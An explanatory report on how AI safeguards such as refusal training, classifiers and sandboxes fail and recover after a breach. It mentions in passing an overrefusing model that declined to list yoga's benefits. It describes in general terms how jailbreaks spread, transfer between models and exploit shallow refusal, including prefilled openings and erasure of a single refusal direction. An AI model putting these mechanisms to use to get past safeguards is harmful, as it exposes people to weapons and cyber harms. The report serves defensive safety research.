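# AI safeguards after a breach: which ones collapse, which ones degrade gracefully, and how they recover

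## What it means for a safeguard to break badly or gracefully

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI system from doing harm or helping someone else do it. Some are trained into the model, while others screen its inputs and outputs or limit what it can access. All of them sometimes fail. One safeguard may fail in a single conversation and protect the next as well as before, while another may be worthless from then on. Security engineers knew about this difference decades before there were AI systems to protect, and DVD encryption is still one of the clearest examples.

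Film studios adopted the Content Scramble System, or CSS, in 1996 and began selling DVDs early the next year. CSS encrypted the film on each disc, and only licensed players held the keys to play it. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms took apart a licensed player's software, found the algorithm and the keys, and wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the protection from discs. Johansen posted it on his web page, and within months hundreds of sites were offering it, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). The studios sent letters demanding its removal, then sued the publishers of a hacker magazine and won an injunction. The publishers then linked to as many other copies as they could. By then the studios had released more than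 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, nearly all of them protected by CSS.

Compromising one player was enough to break CSS because of how the scheme stored its keys. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, explained that each disc carried some 400 copies of its own decryption key, each locked with a different unlock key, so anyone with a single unlock key could open every disc. CSS also used a weak cipher with a 40-bit key, but according to Schneier, a much stronger cipher would not have fixed this flaw. The studios could not change discs they had already sold. Cancelling the first compromised unlock key would have achieved little, because within weeks a published weakness in the cipher apparently let people recover many more.

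The bank card system breaks gracefully. Cards are not hard to steal, but the system survives because the damage from each theft stays small. A thief can spend money only until the owner or the bank notices, and then the bank cancels that card number and sends a new card. Every other card keeps working, because the thief has learned nothing that would help them use it.

AI developers rely on five main kinds of safeguard, which resemble the disc in some respects and the card in others. Refusal training uses examples to adjust the model itself until it declines harmful requests. A classifier is a smaller automated system that blocks requests and answers it classes as harmful. A sandbox confines an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text) to a closed-off computing environment with limited permissions. Monitoring means watching what a system and its users do,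 so that someone can step in. The fifth is control of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so many developers keep them on guarded servers.

A breach is a single failure of a safeguard to stop what it was designed to stop. Carry-over is the protection lost after a breach, beyond the harm of the breach itself. When Johansen's group decrypted its first film, decrypting that copy was the breach, and the exposure of the other 4,000 titles was the carry-over. A brittle safeguard has large carry-over, so a single breach removes most of its protection. A safeguard degrades gracefully when it loses protection in small, bounded and repairable steps as part of a system fails.

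Schneier had explained "brittle" in nearly this sense to Berinato in *Bruce Schneier*, an interview about the 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. The interview describes brittle systems as ones that "fail easily, completely and catastrophically", like a house of cards, whereas resilient systems stay secure when one part fails because other parts back it up. This definition combines how easily a safeguard fails, which depends on its strength, with how completely it fails, which depends on carry-over. Because a safeguard can be very hard to break and still fail completely the first time it is broken, this report uses "brittle" to refer only to carry-over.

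### Four questions to ask after a breach

One can roughly judge how far the effects of a breach extend beyond the first attack by asking whether others can repeat the attack, whether it works elsewhere, what else it gives the attacker access to, and whether the defender can repair the loss.

Whether others can repeat an attack depends largely on whether the attacker can write it down. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next of the same design. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) points out that hotel key-card locks are different. Someone who finds a flaw in the design can make a card that opens every door, then publish the software so that people with no skill can do the same. Schneier calls a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once a class break. The New York court compared the spread of DeCSS to a disease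 that passes from person to person, which continues after doctors have found the first patient, whereas sickness from a poisoned well ends when the well is closed. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, is often only a piece of text, and in that respect it is closer to a program than to a lockpicker's skill.

An attack that anyone can repeat may still work on only one target. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, drew this distinction for copy protection. It assumed that somebody would eventually break any individual player, whether hardware or software. A scheme is weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if the knowledge gained from breaking one player also opens others of the same kind. The paper's standard example of a weak scheme was CSS, the encryption used on DVDs.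 The paper also estimated that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. Satellite companies, which send one signal to perhaps millions of homes, therefore stand to lose more than cable companies, which can more cheaply send different signals to small groups. A popular AI service is closer to the satellite company, because copies of one model serve a great many customers and a prompt that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the rest.

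A breach's blast radius is everything an attacker can damage once a given component has failed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, helps trace it by distinguishing faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or an intrusion, an error is the bad internal state it produces, and a failure is the point at which the system stops delivering the service that others count on. Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, show these as a chain that continues past the failure, because the failure of one component is a fault in whatever depends on it. If an agent escapes its sandbox onto a machine that holds nothing of value, the chain stops there, but if the machine holds the passwords to a company's payroll system, the sandbox's failure becomes a fault in that system.

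Designers can plan ahead to keep one failure from leading to others. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles, two of which directly concern how far the damage from a breach spreads. Separation of privilege makes access depend on more than one condition, so that defeating one protection does not give an attacker everything. Least common mechanism means minimizing what all users share. The CSS keys violated both principles. Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if a shared weakness can make them all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

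The disc and the bank card differ most in repair, and some losses can't be repaired at all. In the 2003 interview, Berinato brought up a graduate student who had mapped the United States telecommunications network from largely public sources. A group of company executives had told the student to surrender the laptop to the authorities and leave their conference. Schneier said that leaving the network insecure and hiding its weak points is brittle, because a secret can't be made secret again once it gets out. Where repair is possible, it usually starts when somebody notices the breach. *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) presents protocols that detect when someone has misused a key or password, without false alarms, so that the system can cancel it automatically. Such detection shortens the exposure window, which is the time from the first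 use of a working attack until someone stops it.

Cryptographers have taken the question of repair furthest. They long assumed that once an attacker had copied every secret on one person's device, nothing sent to or from that person could be safe again. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt (2016), in *On post-compromise security*, gave the first definitions of security regained after such a theft and proved that some protocols achieve it. The trick is to keep mixing fresh random secrets into the keys as messages go back and forth. A thief who copied yesterday's keys and then misses an exchange of fresh secrets can no longer follow the conversation. Garratt, in *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, a talk about a widely used messaging protocol, described the gain from the attacker's side:

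- Against the oldest protocols, an attacker can record encrypted traffic, steal the long-term key years later and then read everything.
- Newer protocols force the attacker to steal the key first, wait for an interesting conversation, and intercept it as it happens.
- With post-compromise security the attacker has to strike immediately after the theft and then keep attacking, because a pause lets the channel heal.

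*How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, classifies protocols by how quickly they recover from a compromise, measured by the number of messages exposed before the channel recovers.

*Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024) proves that a messaging app cannot heal completely from a breach if it lets users back into their conversations after they lose a phone or restore an old backup. The Signal app, for instance, keeps up to 40 parallel sessions between two users and lets a user who has lost the state of an old session open a new one. An attacker with that user's long-term secrets can open one too, even after every existing session has healed. For any safeguard, then, a repair has to change something the attacker already knows or holds, and a recovery route kept open for honest users needs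 as much protection as the normal way in.

### Strength and gracefulness are separate properties

How often a safeguard breaks is different from how much is lost when it does. Suppose a hypothetical building has a thousand doors and could use either of two locks. Burglars defeat the first lock once every ten years on average, but they can then open every door until the locks are replaced, which takes thirty days. They defeat the second lock every month, and each time they can open one door for one day.

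Count the loss in door-days, one door-day being one door open to burglars for one day. If a safeguard suffers *λ* breaches a year, each with direct harm *h* and carry-over *c*, the expected loss per year is

*λ* × (*h* + *c*).

For the first lock, *λ* is 0.1 breaches a year. Each breach exposes 1,000 doors for 30 days, or 30,000 door-days. One of those is the direct harm (the door the burglar came for, on the first day), and the other 29,999 are carry-over. The expected loss is therefore 3,000 door-days a year. For the second lock, *λ* is 12, the direct harm *h* is 1 and the carry-over *c* is zero, so the expected loss is 12 door-days a year. The second lock breaks 120 times as often, but its expected loss is 250 times smaller. For the first lock to match it, the locksmith would have to replace all 1,000 locks in just under three hours after a breach.

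In about nine years out of ten, the first lock has no breaches and the second has a dozen, so a manager who compared those annual reports would wrongly choose the first. Schneier made the same observation about insurance. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, whereas a flood reaches everyone or no one, so a long period without floods is a poor guide to the size of the eventual loss. Unlike floods, attackers look for the weakness that gains them the most, so they have reason to put far more effort into a lock that opens a thousand doors than into one that opens a single door. The breach rate of a brittle safeguard may therefore rise as more people depend on it, in which case the figure of once in ten years, measured while the building was half empty, would no longer hold.

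A serious objection is that the sum treats every door-day as equal. Suppose one room holds something that nobody can put back, such as instructions for making a weapon, and burglars can choose their door. They then need only one door for one day, and they get about 120 chances in a decade with the second lock, compared with one with the first. Graceful degradation reduces *c* but not *h*. Where a single breach could be a catastrophe, a safeguard has to be strong, and one that fails often in small ways may be the worse choice.

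In dependability research, Avizienis and colleagues listed four means of making a system dependable: fault prevention, fault tolerance, fault removal and fault forecasting. Prevention lowers the breach rate, while tolerance limits what faults lead to once they get in. Most work on carry-over is a form of tolerance. The designers of the Advanced Access Content System, which succeeded CSS for high-definition discs, improved both prevention and tolerance through two independent changes. They replaced the 40-bit cipher with a 128-bit one, which made the protection stronger, and added a way to revoke compromised keys, which limited the damage from a stolen key.

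Companies have some reason to neglect tolerance, because it costs money every year but shows its value only in a year when a safeguard fails. Raghavan and Schneier, in *Market-Driven Brittleness*, argued that economic incentives push firms to build internet systems as brittle as they can get away with, and that the remedy is to break things deliberately and repeatedly and fix what breaks. For AI safeguards the equivalent is red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a safeguard to find its weaknesses. A red team that reports only whether it got in has measured the safeguard's strength. To learn about carry-over, it also has to find out what else the successful attack opens and how long a repair takes.

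### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard can also stop working without an attack, for example when a classifier's server crashes or a monitor loses its connection. The system then either lets requests through unchecked (failing open) or blocks them all until someone restores the check (failing closed).

Saltzer and Schroeder favoured safeguards that fail closed. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. A mistake then tends to lock out a legitimate user, who will complain, rather than admit an intruder, who won't. But the safe direction depends on the harm being considered. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit that keeps outsiders from getting in but lets people inside get out in an emergency. Some AI services face a similar conflict, since blocking every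 request may hurt people who depend on the answers. Developers can reduce this conflict with a fallback, meaning a more limited mode or weaker model that takes over when a safeguard triggers or fails.

Whether a safeguard fails open or closed doesn't determine whether it is strong or graceful. DVD players failed closed, showing no picture without a valid key. That rule didn't stop DeCSS, which had the keys, so the scheme detected no failure. Similarly, a classifier fooled by a jailbreak is still running normally when it labels a harmful request harmless, so a rule for handling crashes doesn't apply.

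Failing open can be graceful. If a monitor lets traffic pass for ten minutes while a spare starts up, the gap is short and closes without anyone's help. This holds only if attackers cannot cause the outage themselves. If they can, they can repeat the breach at will when the safeguard fails open, or shut down the service when it fails closed.

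## How one successful attack is repeated, adapted and reused

A jailbreak can keep doing damage long after the conversation in which it first worked. Other people may copy the text and use it on the same model. Copying spreads fastest, but a developer who sees the text can block it. Somebody may also rewrite the text to get past a different model's safeguards, which takes more skill, and blocking the original does not stop the new version. Even failed attempts can help an attacker, because each refusal gives a hint about what the system blocks and what it lets through. A developer who counts only breaches will miss these attempts.

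### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets an answer to one harmful request or a few similar ones. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that reliably produces harmful and accurate information.

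A jailbreak's breadth matters little when one answer is enough to do the harm, such as one abusive message. But building a weapon or breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and an attacker may need help with most of them. Suppose a project raises 20 questions that a model would refuse, and each jailbreak takes five hours to find. (Davies' team needed about that long to get one model to answer biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model.) An attacker who finds only narrow jailbreaks has to search again for every question, for a total of 100 hours, while a universal jailbreak takes five hours to find and works on all 20. The longer search also gives the provider many more failed attempts to notice.

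### Counting the harmful answers

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much harm one technique can do:

harmful answers = people holding the technique × uses per person per day × exposure window in days × share of answers that are useful.

In one invented case, someone posts a universal jailbreak on a forum. Five hundred people each use it four times a day for 30 days, and 90% of the answers are useful, which makes 500 × 4 × 30 × 0.9 = 54,000 harmful answers. In a second invented case, one person finds a narrow jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it four times a day until the developer stops it two days later. Half the answers are useful, which makes 1 × 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4 harmful answers.

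Both cases begin with a single breach, but the public case produces 13,500 times as many harmful answers. It involves 500 times as many people, an exposure window 15 times as long and a share of useful answers 1.8 times as high. If the first useful answer counts as the direct harm, the other 53,999 in the public case are carry-over.

Each kind of safeguard reduces different factors. Refusal training and classifiers mostly lower the share of useful answers, since they can still stop some requests from a person who knows a working technique. Monitoring can shorten the exposure window if somebody acts on what it finds, and a provider that closes accounts or caps requests also lowers the number of uses per day. Developers have the least influence over how many people know a technique, although paying people who report jailbreaks privately may keep some off the forums. Control of the weights keeps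 the exposure window finite, because a technique that works on a published model keeps working as long as anyone has a copy. A sandbox limits how much damage each of an agent's harmful actions can do, but it doesn't affect the number of answers a chatbot gives.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the way a technique usually spreads. Suppose one person has it for the first three days, and the number of people doubles every three days, reaching 512 for the last three days of the month. If each person uses it four times a day and 90% of the answers are useful, the month's total is about 11,000 useful answers. If the developer closes the hole after 15 days, the total is about 335. Halving the window therefore removes 97% of the harm, compared with only half when the number of people is fixed. The factors also affect one another, since the developer is more likely to notice a jailbreak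 that 500 people are using than one that a single person keeps secret.

The count also ignores how severe each answer is, which is a larger omission. If the forum's readers are mostly curious and keep asking the same dozen questions, their 54,000 answers may do less harm than four answers to one person with a laboratory. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and their ease of deployment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also drafted a framework for jailbreak severity. Such a rating could be used to weight each answer in the sum.

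### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measured how cheaply an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together, in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

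Testing every combination in full would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

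| Model and developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

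The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower bound. A thousand failures don't rule out a working combination, but they make it likely that fewer than about three in a thousand work, so an attacker searching at random should expect to pay for a long search. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone, the cost was $24.

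Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Yet both sets did best against the same models in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones. A low-effort random search should therefore show defenders roughly where a skilled attacker will get in.

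Automated graders decided whether each attack had succeeded, and Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people judged safe, and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### From one model to another

A jailbreak can work on a model its inventor never studied. The best-known early demonstration is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in 2023. They ran an automated search on small open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and found strings of text that also drew harmful answers from commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Bard. The search did not require access to the commercial models' internals. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the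 limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop podcast from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that still transferred from small open-weight models to frontier systems.

The FAR.AI counts give a rough measure of how well attacks transfer between models. The red-teamer did not tailor the 500 combinations to any one model. Of these, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5, 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 385 and 231 add up to 616, at least 116 combinations must have been universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though perhaps in different domains. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the target model's defences.

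New versions of a model do not reliably block old attacks either. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it on the successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After about 15 minutes of effort, it worked unchanged on every harmful request tested, although the model had refused all the same kinds of request when the team asked directly. Results for Grok were mixed. Experts' combinations yielded ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version had as many or more in each of the other four domains.

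Developers can make their models much harder to break. Davies' team broke one model in about ten minutes using a public attack the team already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. Davies credited targeted investment in safeguards, and found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The institute had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

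Timm and colleagues reworded public jailbreaks because they expected exact copies to do poorly, since providers patch attacks that circulate widely. They assumed that the underlying mechanism would still work in new wording, but did not measure how well the original prompts would have done. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* provides some evidence for their premise, reporting that one filter's detection rate fell from about 91% on public benchmarks to 33.8% on previously unseen attacks. F5's researchers had seen a similar gap when they wrote new variations of known attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clear exception, because nobody seems to have patched it against even the exact text.

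In the forum example, a patch of this kind would stop all 500 people at once if they could only copy the prompt. But if one of them can rewrite it and posts the new version, the other 499 can resume the attack. Blocking a particular text therefore shortens the exposure window for that text, but may do little about the mechanism behind it.

People whom one provider blocks can also try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker will probably try several models after one refusal, so overall security depends greatly on the available models with the weakest safeguards. The argument is strongest when those models are nearly as capable as the better-protected ones. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, allow it to help develop cyber exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step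 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. An attacker who turned to Kimi K3 would therefore lose a good deal of help, while one who switched between the flagship models in FAR.AI's test might lose much less.

### Learning from failed attempts

Attackers often succeed more when they keep going after a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* compared single prompts with attacks over several turns on 15 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of the single prompts and 11.16% of the longer attacks succeeded. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. The longer attacks succeeded less often than single prompts against three of Amazon's Nova models. The increases do not measure the attacker's learning alone, since a longer conversation also gives the attacker more tries.

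Software can do the learning too, through dynamic attacks that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its replies. FAR.AI's July tests deliberately excluded these and used only static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance. Timm and colleagues explained that dynamic attacks cost far more to run but can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static ones stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that common, ready-made techniques fail on them, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with time and money would fail.

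Tests of slightly older models show more clearly what such an attacker can gain. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a dynamic attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the company's own classifiers. One run produced 135 pieces of text that could be attached to new questions. With them, between 92% and 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts got past the classifiers on three Claude models. The search is expensive, but it only has to be run once. Other people can then copy the resulting text, so knowledge from failed attempts can become a public jailbreak that takes no skill to use.

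The July ranking calls for caution for other reasons too. The dollar figures are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and the test did not measure whether the jailbroken answers were accurate. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That is a fair objection to comparing raw counts, but it does less to explain away 231 jailbreaks that each succeeded on at least three quarters of a set of requests about weapons or cyberattacks. A model could also have earned a perfect score by refusing every request, even harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that addresses this problem by scoring both how well models answer harmless requests and whether their refusals hold under common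 attacks.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt gets through on newer models. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures cannot be converted into FAR.AI's dollar costs, and a successful attempt may break the safeguards only narrowly. Small rates still add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, 50 at 1.4% each would give about an even chance of at least one success.

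Real attempts are far from independent. In one set of public red-teaming results from Gray Swan covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 of them ever succeeded, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of about 133 each. Some were probably more skilled or tried harder, but the pattern is also what one would expect if people repeatedly reuse an attack that works.

Some models remain far easier to break than any of these. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found in November that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. Adding the same short text to each request raised the rate to as much as 99.4%, and the text worked in every domain tested.

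### Jailbroken answers have become more useful

The last factor in the harm model, the share of answers that are useful, used to offer some protection even after a breach. A jailbroken model may comply and still get the answer wrong. In 2025 Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, and then jailbroke the models. Accuracy fell by up to 92% from its level before the models were made to refuse, and this loss of ability is called the jailbreak tax.

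Part of the loss in answer quality after a jailbreak comes from disguising the request. Many jailbreaks hide a request in a cipher, and a weak model that cannot decode the cipher cannot answer the question. Stronger safeguards therefore also helped defenders by lowering answer quality, since attackers who needed a more elaborate disguise would tend to get worse answers.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, has shrunk as models have improved. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of mostly biological questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7% on average and only about 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Versions of that attack that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy further. Even with the average loss,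 the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's staff studied only their own company's models, but Struppek and colleagues saw much the same in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues' use of multiple-choice questions is a better reason for doubt, because picking the right option from a list is easier than writing instructions that work.

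The smaller loss of accuracy matters most for harms that take many steps. In a 20-step project where one wrong answer ruins everything and the attacker cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed about 36% of the time. A jailbreak that cuts the model's per-step accuracy by 33.1% would lower that chance to less than one in 8,000, while a 7.7% cut would lower it to about one in 14. With the strongest models, developers therefore have much less reason than before to hope that an attacker who gets past the safeguards will still fail at a later step.

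Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work. Across the Claude models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance on an agentic task by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on jailbreaks meaningfully weakening a frontier model when arguing that it is safe to release.

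## Refusal training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the answer so far, and adds one of the more likely tokens to the answer. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, some of it harmful. The resulting model, called a base model, rarely refuses anything. Developers then train it on harmful requests paired with refusals and, in a second stage, reward answers that human raters or other models rate higher. Both stages adjust the model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of a harmful request.

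Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, explain that safety training suppresses harmful knowledge without removing it. Because the training adds no separate barrier, a prompt that shifts the model's output probabilities far enough will bring out an answer the model could have given all along. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the same tendency to refuse and the same vulnerability. The breach carries over to later conversations because people reuse the technique, which works until the developer retrains the model or blocks the technique from outside, for instance with a classifier.

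### From the first word to the last

When a user asks Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat how to break into a house, it begins with "I cannot" and goes on refusing for about 300 tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that refusals depend heavily on those first words. Given 330 harmful requests, this model and a small Gemma model from Google each opened with one or two stock phrases about 96% of the time. The team then supplied the first few words of a refusal to the base models, which had no refusal training. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Refusals in ordinary text rarely turn into compliance halfway through, so a base model that has started one usually finishes it.

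Refusal training could thus get most of its effect by changing only the opening of an answer, and Qi and colleagues found that it largely does. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differed from its base model's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The trained Llama model almost never gave a harmful answer on its own. When the team supplied the first five tokens of one, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%.

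A simple product explains why a model can look safe and still fail this way:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a harmful opening × chance of continuing harmfully after that opening.

If training makes only the first factor small, the opening is a single point of failure. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. Ordinary users then get a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 requests, but an attacker who secures the opening succeeds nine times out of ten. If training had also cut the second factor to 0.05, the attacker would succeed one time in 20.

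Refusal training mainly affects the opening of a response, partly because of the examples it uses. Qi and colleagues noted that people who write example answers do not naturally begin to help and then refuse. In the reward stage, a model that already opens with refusals seldom produces a harmful beginning, so training almost never penalises what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are uncertain. If a base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − *ε*, the effect of that token on the weights is smaller than *C*√(2*ε*), where *C* is a constant. Once a refusal is under way, its next words are easy to predict, so *ε* is small and the later tokens change the weights little. The proof describes an idealised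 case, since the probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, not close to 1. They consider that high for open-ended text, where many different words would do.

The same tendency to continue as before can cause trouble later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues found that even a long refusal could turn harmful partway through and then stay harmful. Protecting only the opening, the best-known weak point, would therefore not be enough.

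*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes refusal in current models as shallow in this sense, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open challenge. But both rely on the 2024 findings, which came from models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Outsiders don't have the access needed to repeat the token-by-token comparison on a leading commercial model, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

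### One direction inside the model

Refusal also has a weak point in the model's internal activity. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. For 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they compared each model's average activity on 128 harmful instructions with its average on 128 harmless ones.

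"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that one direction in a model's internal activations controlled refusal in every model tested. When the researchers erased that direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

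If refusals about weapons, fraud and defamation all depend on one internal signal, suppressing it disables them all, a common-cause failure within a single safeguard. Anyone with the weights can suppress the signal permanently. Arditi and colleagues found that some jailbreak texts also weaken it, so people without the weights may get part of the effect with a prompt. That may be one reason a few lines of text could get past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals in every domain tested.

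In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent refusal directions, and regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Erasing any direction in such a region still makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, so the other directions do not serve as backups.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests that are merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. These kinds of refusal had different directions in the models' activations, but strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, as if they shared one control. Erasing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while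 the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. A model can therefore keep some ability to refuse after such an attack, but not for the harmful requests that matter most for safety.

Recognising harm appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) cites experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which jailbroken models complied while their internal activity still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but that it appears mainly at the special markers that normally open the model's turn and hardly at all in the words of the answer. Developers may therefore be able to use the signal to stop a harmful answer partway through, even after a successful jailbreak.

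### How one concession leads to another

The tendency to continue as before also applies across a conversation, because each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier answers. If the model has already helped with two mildly harmful requests, the third follows a pattern of helping. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which gradual escalation, or hundreds of earlier examples of compliance, made harmful answers more likely.

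Refusals have the opposite effect. The same review cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.6% of those that opened with a refusal. Some of that difference surely comes from the requests, since a model is more likely to open with a refusal when a request is blatant. But Wei and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that inserting artificial refusals into conversations reduced later attack success, so earlier refusals seem to have an effect of their own.

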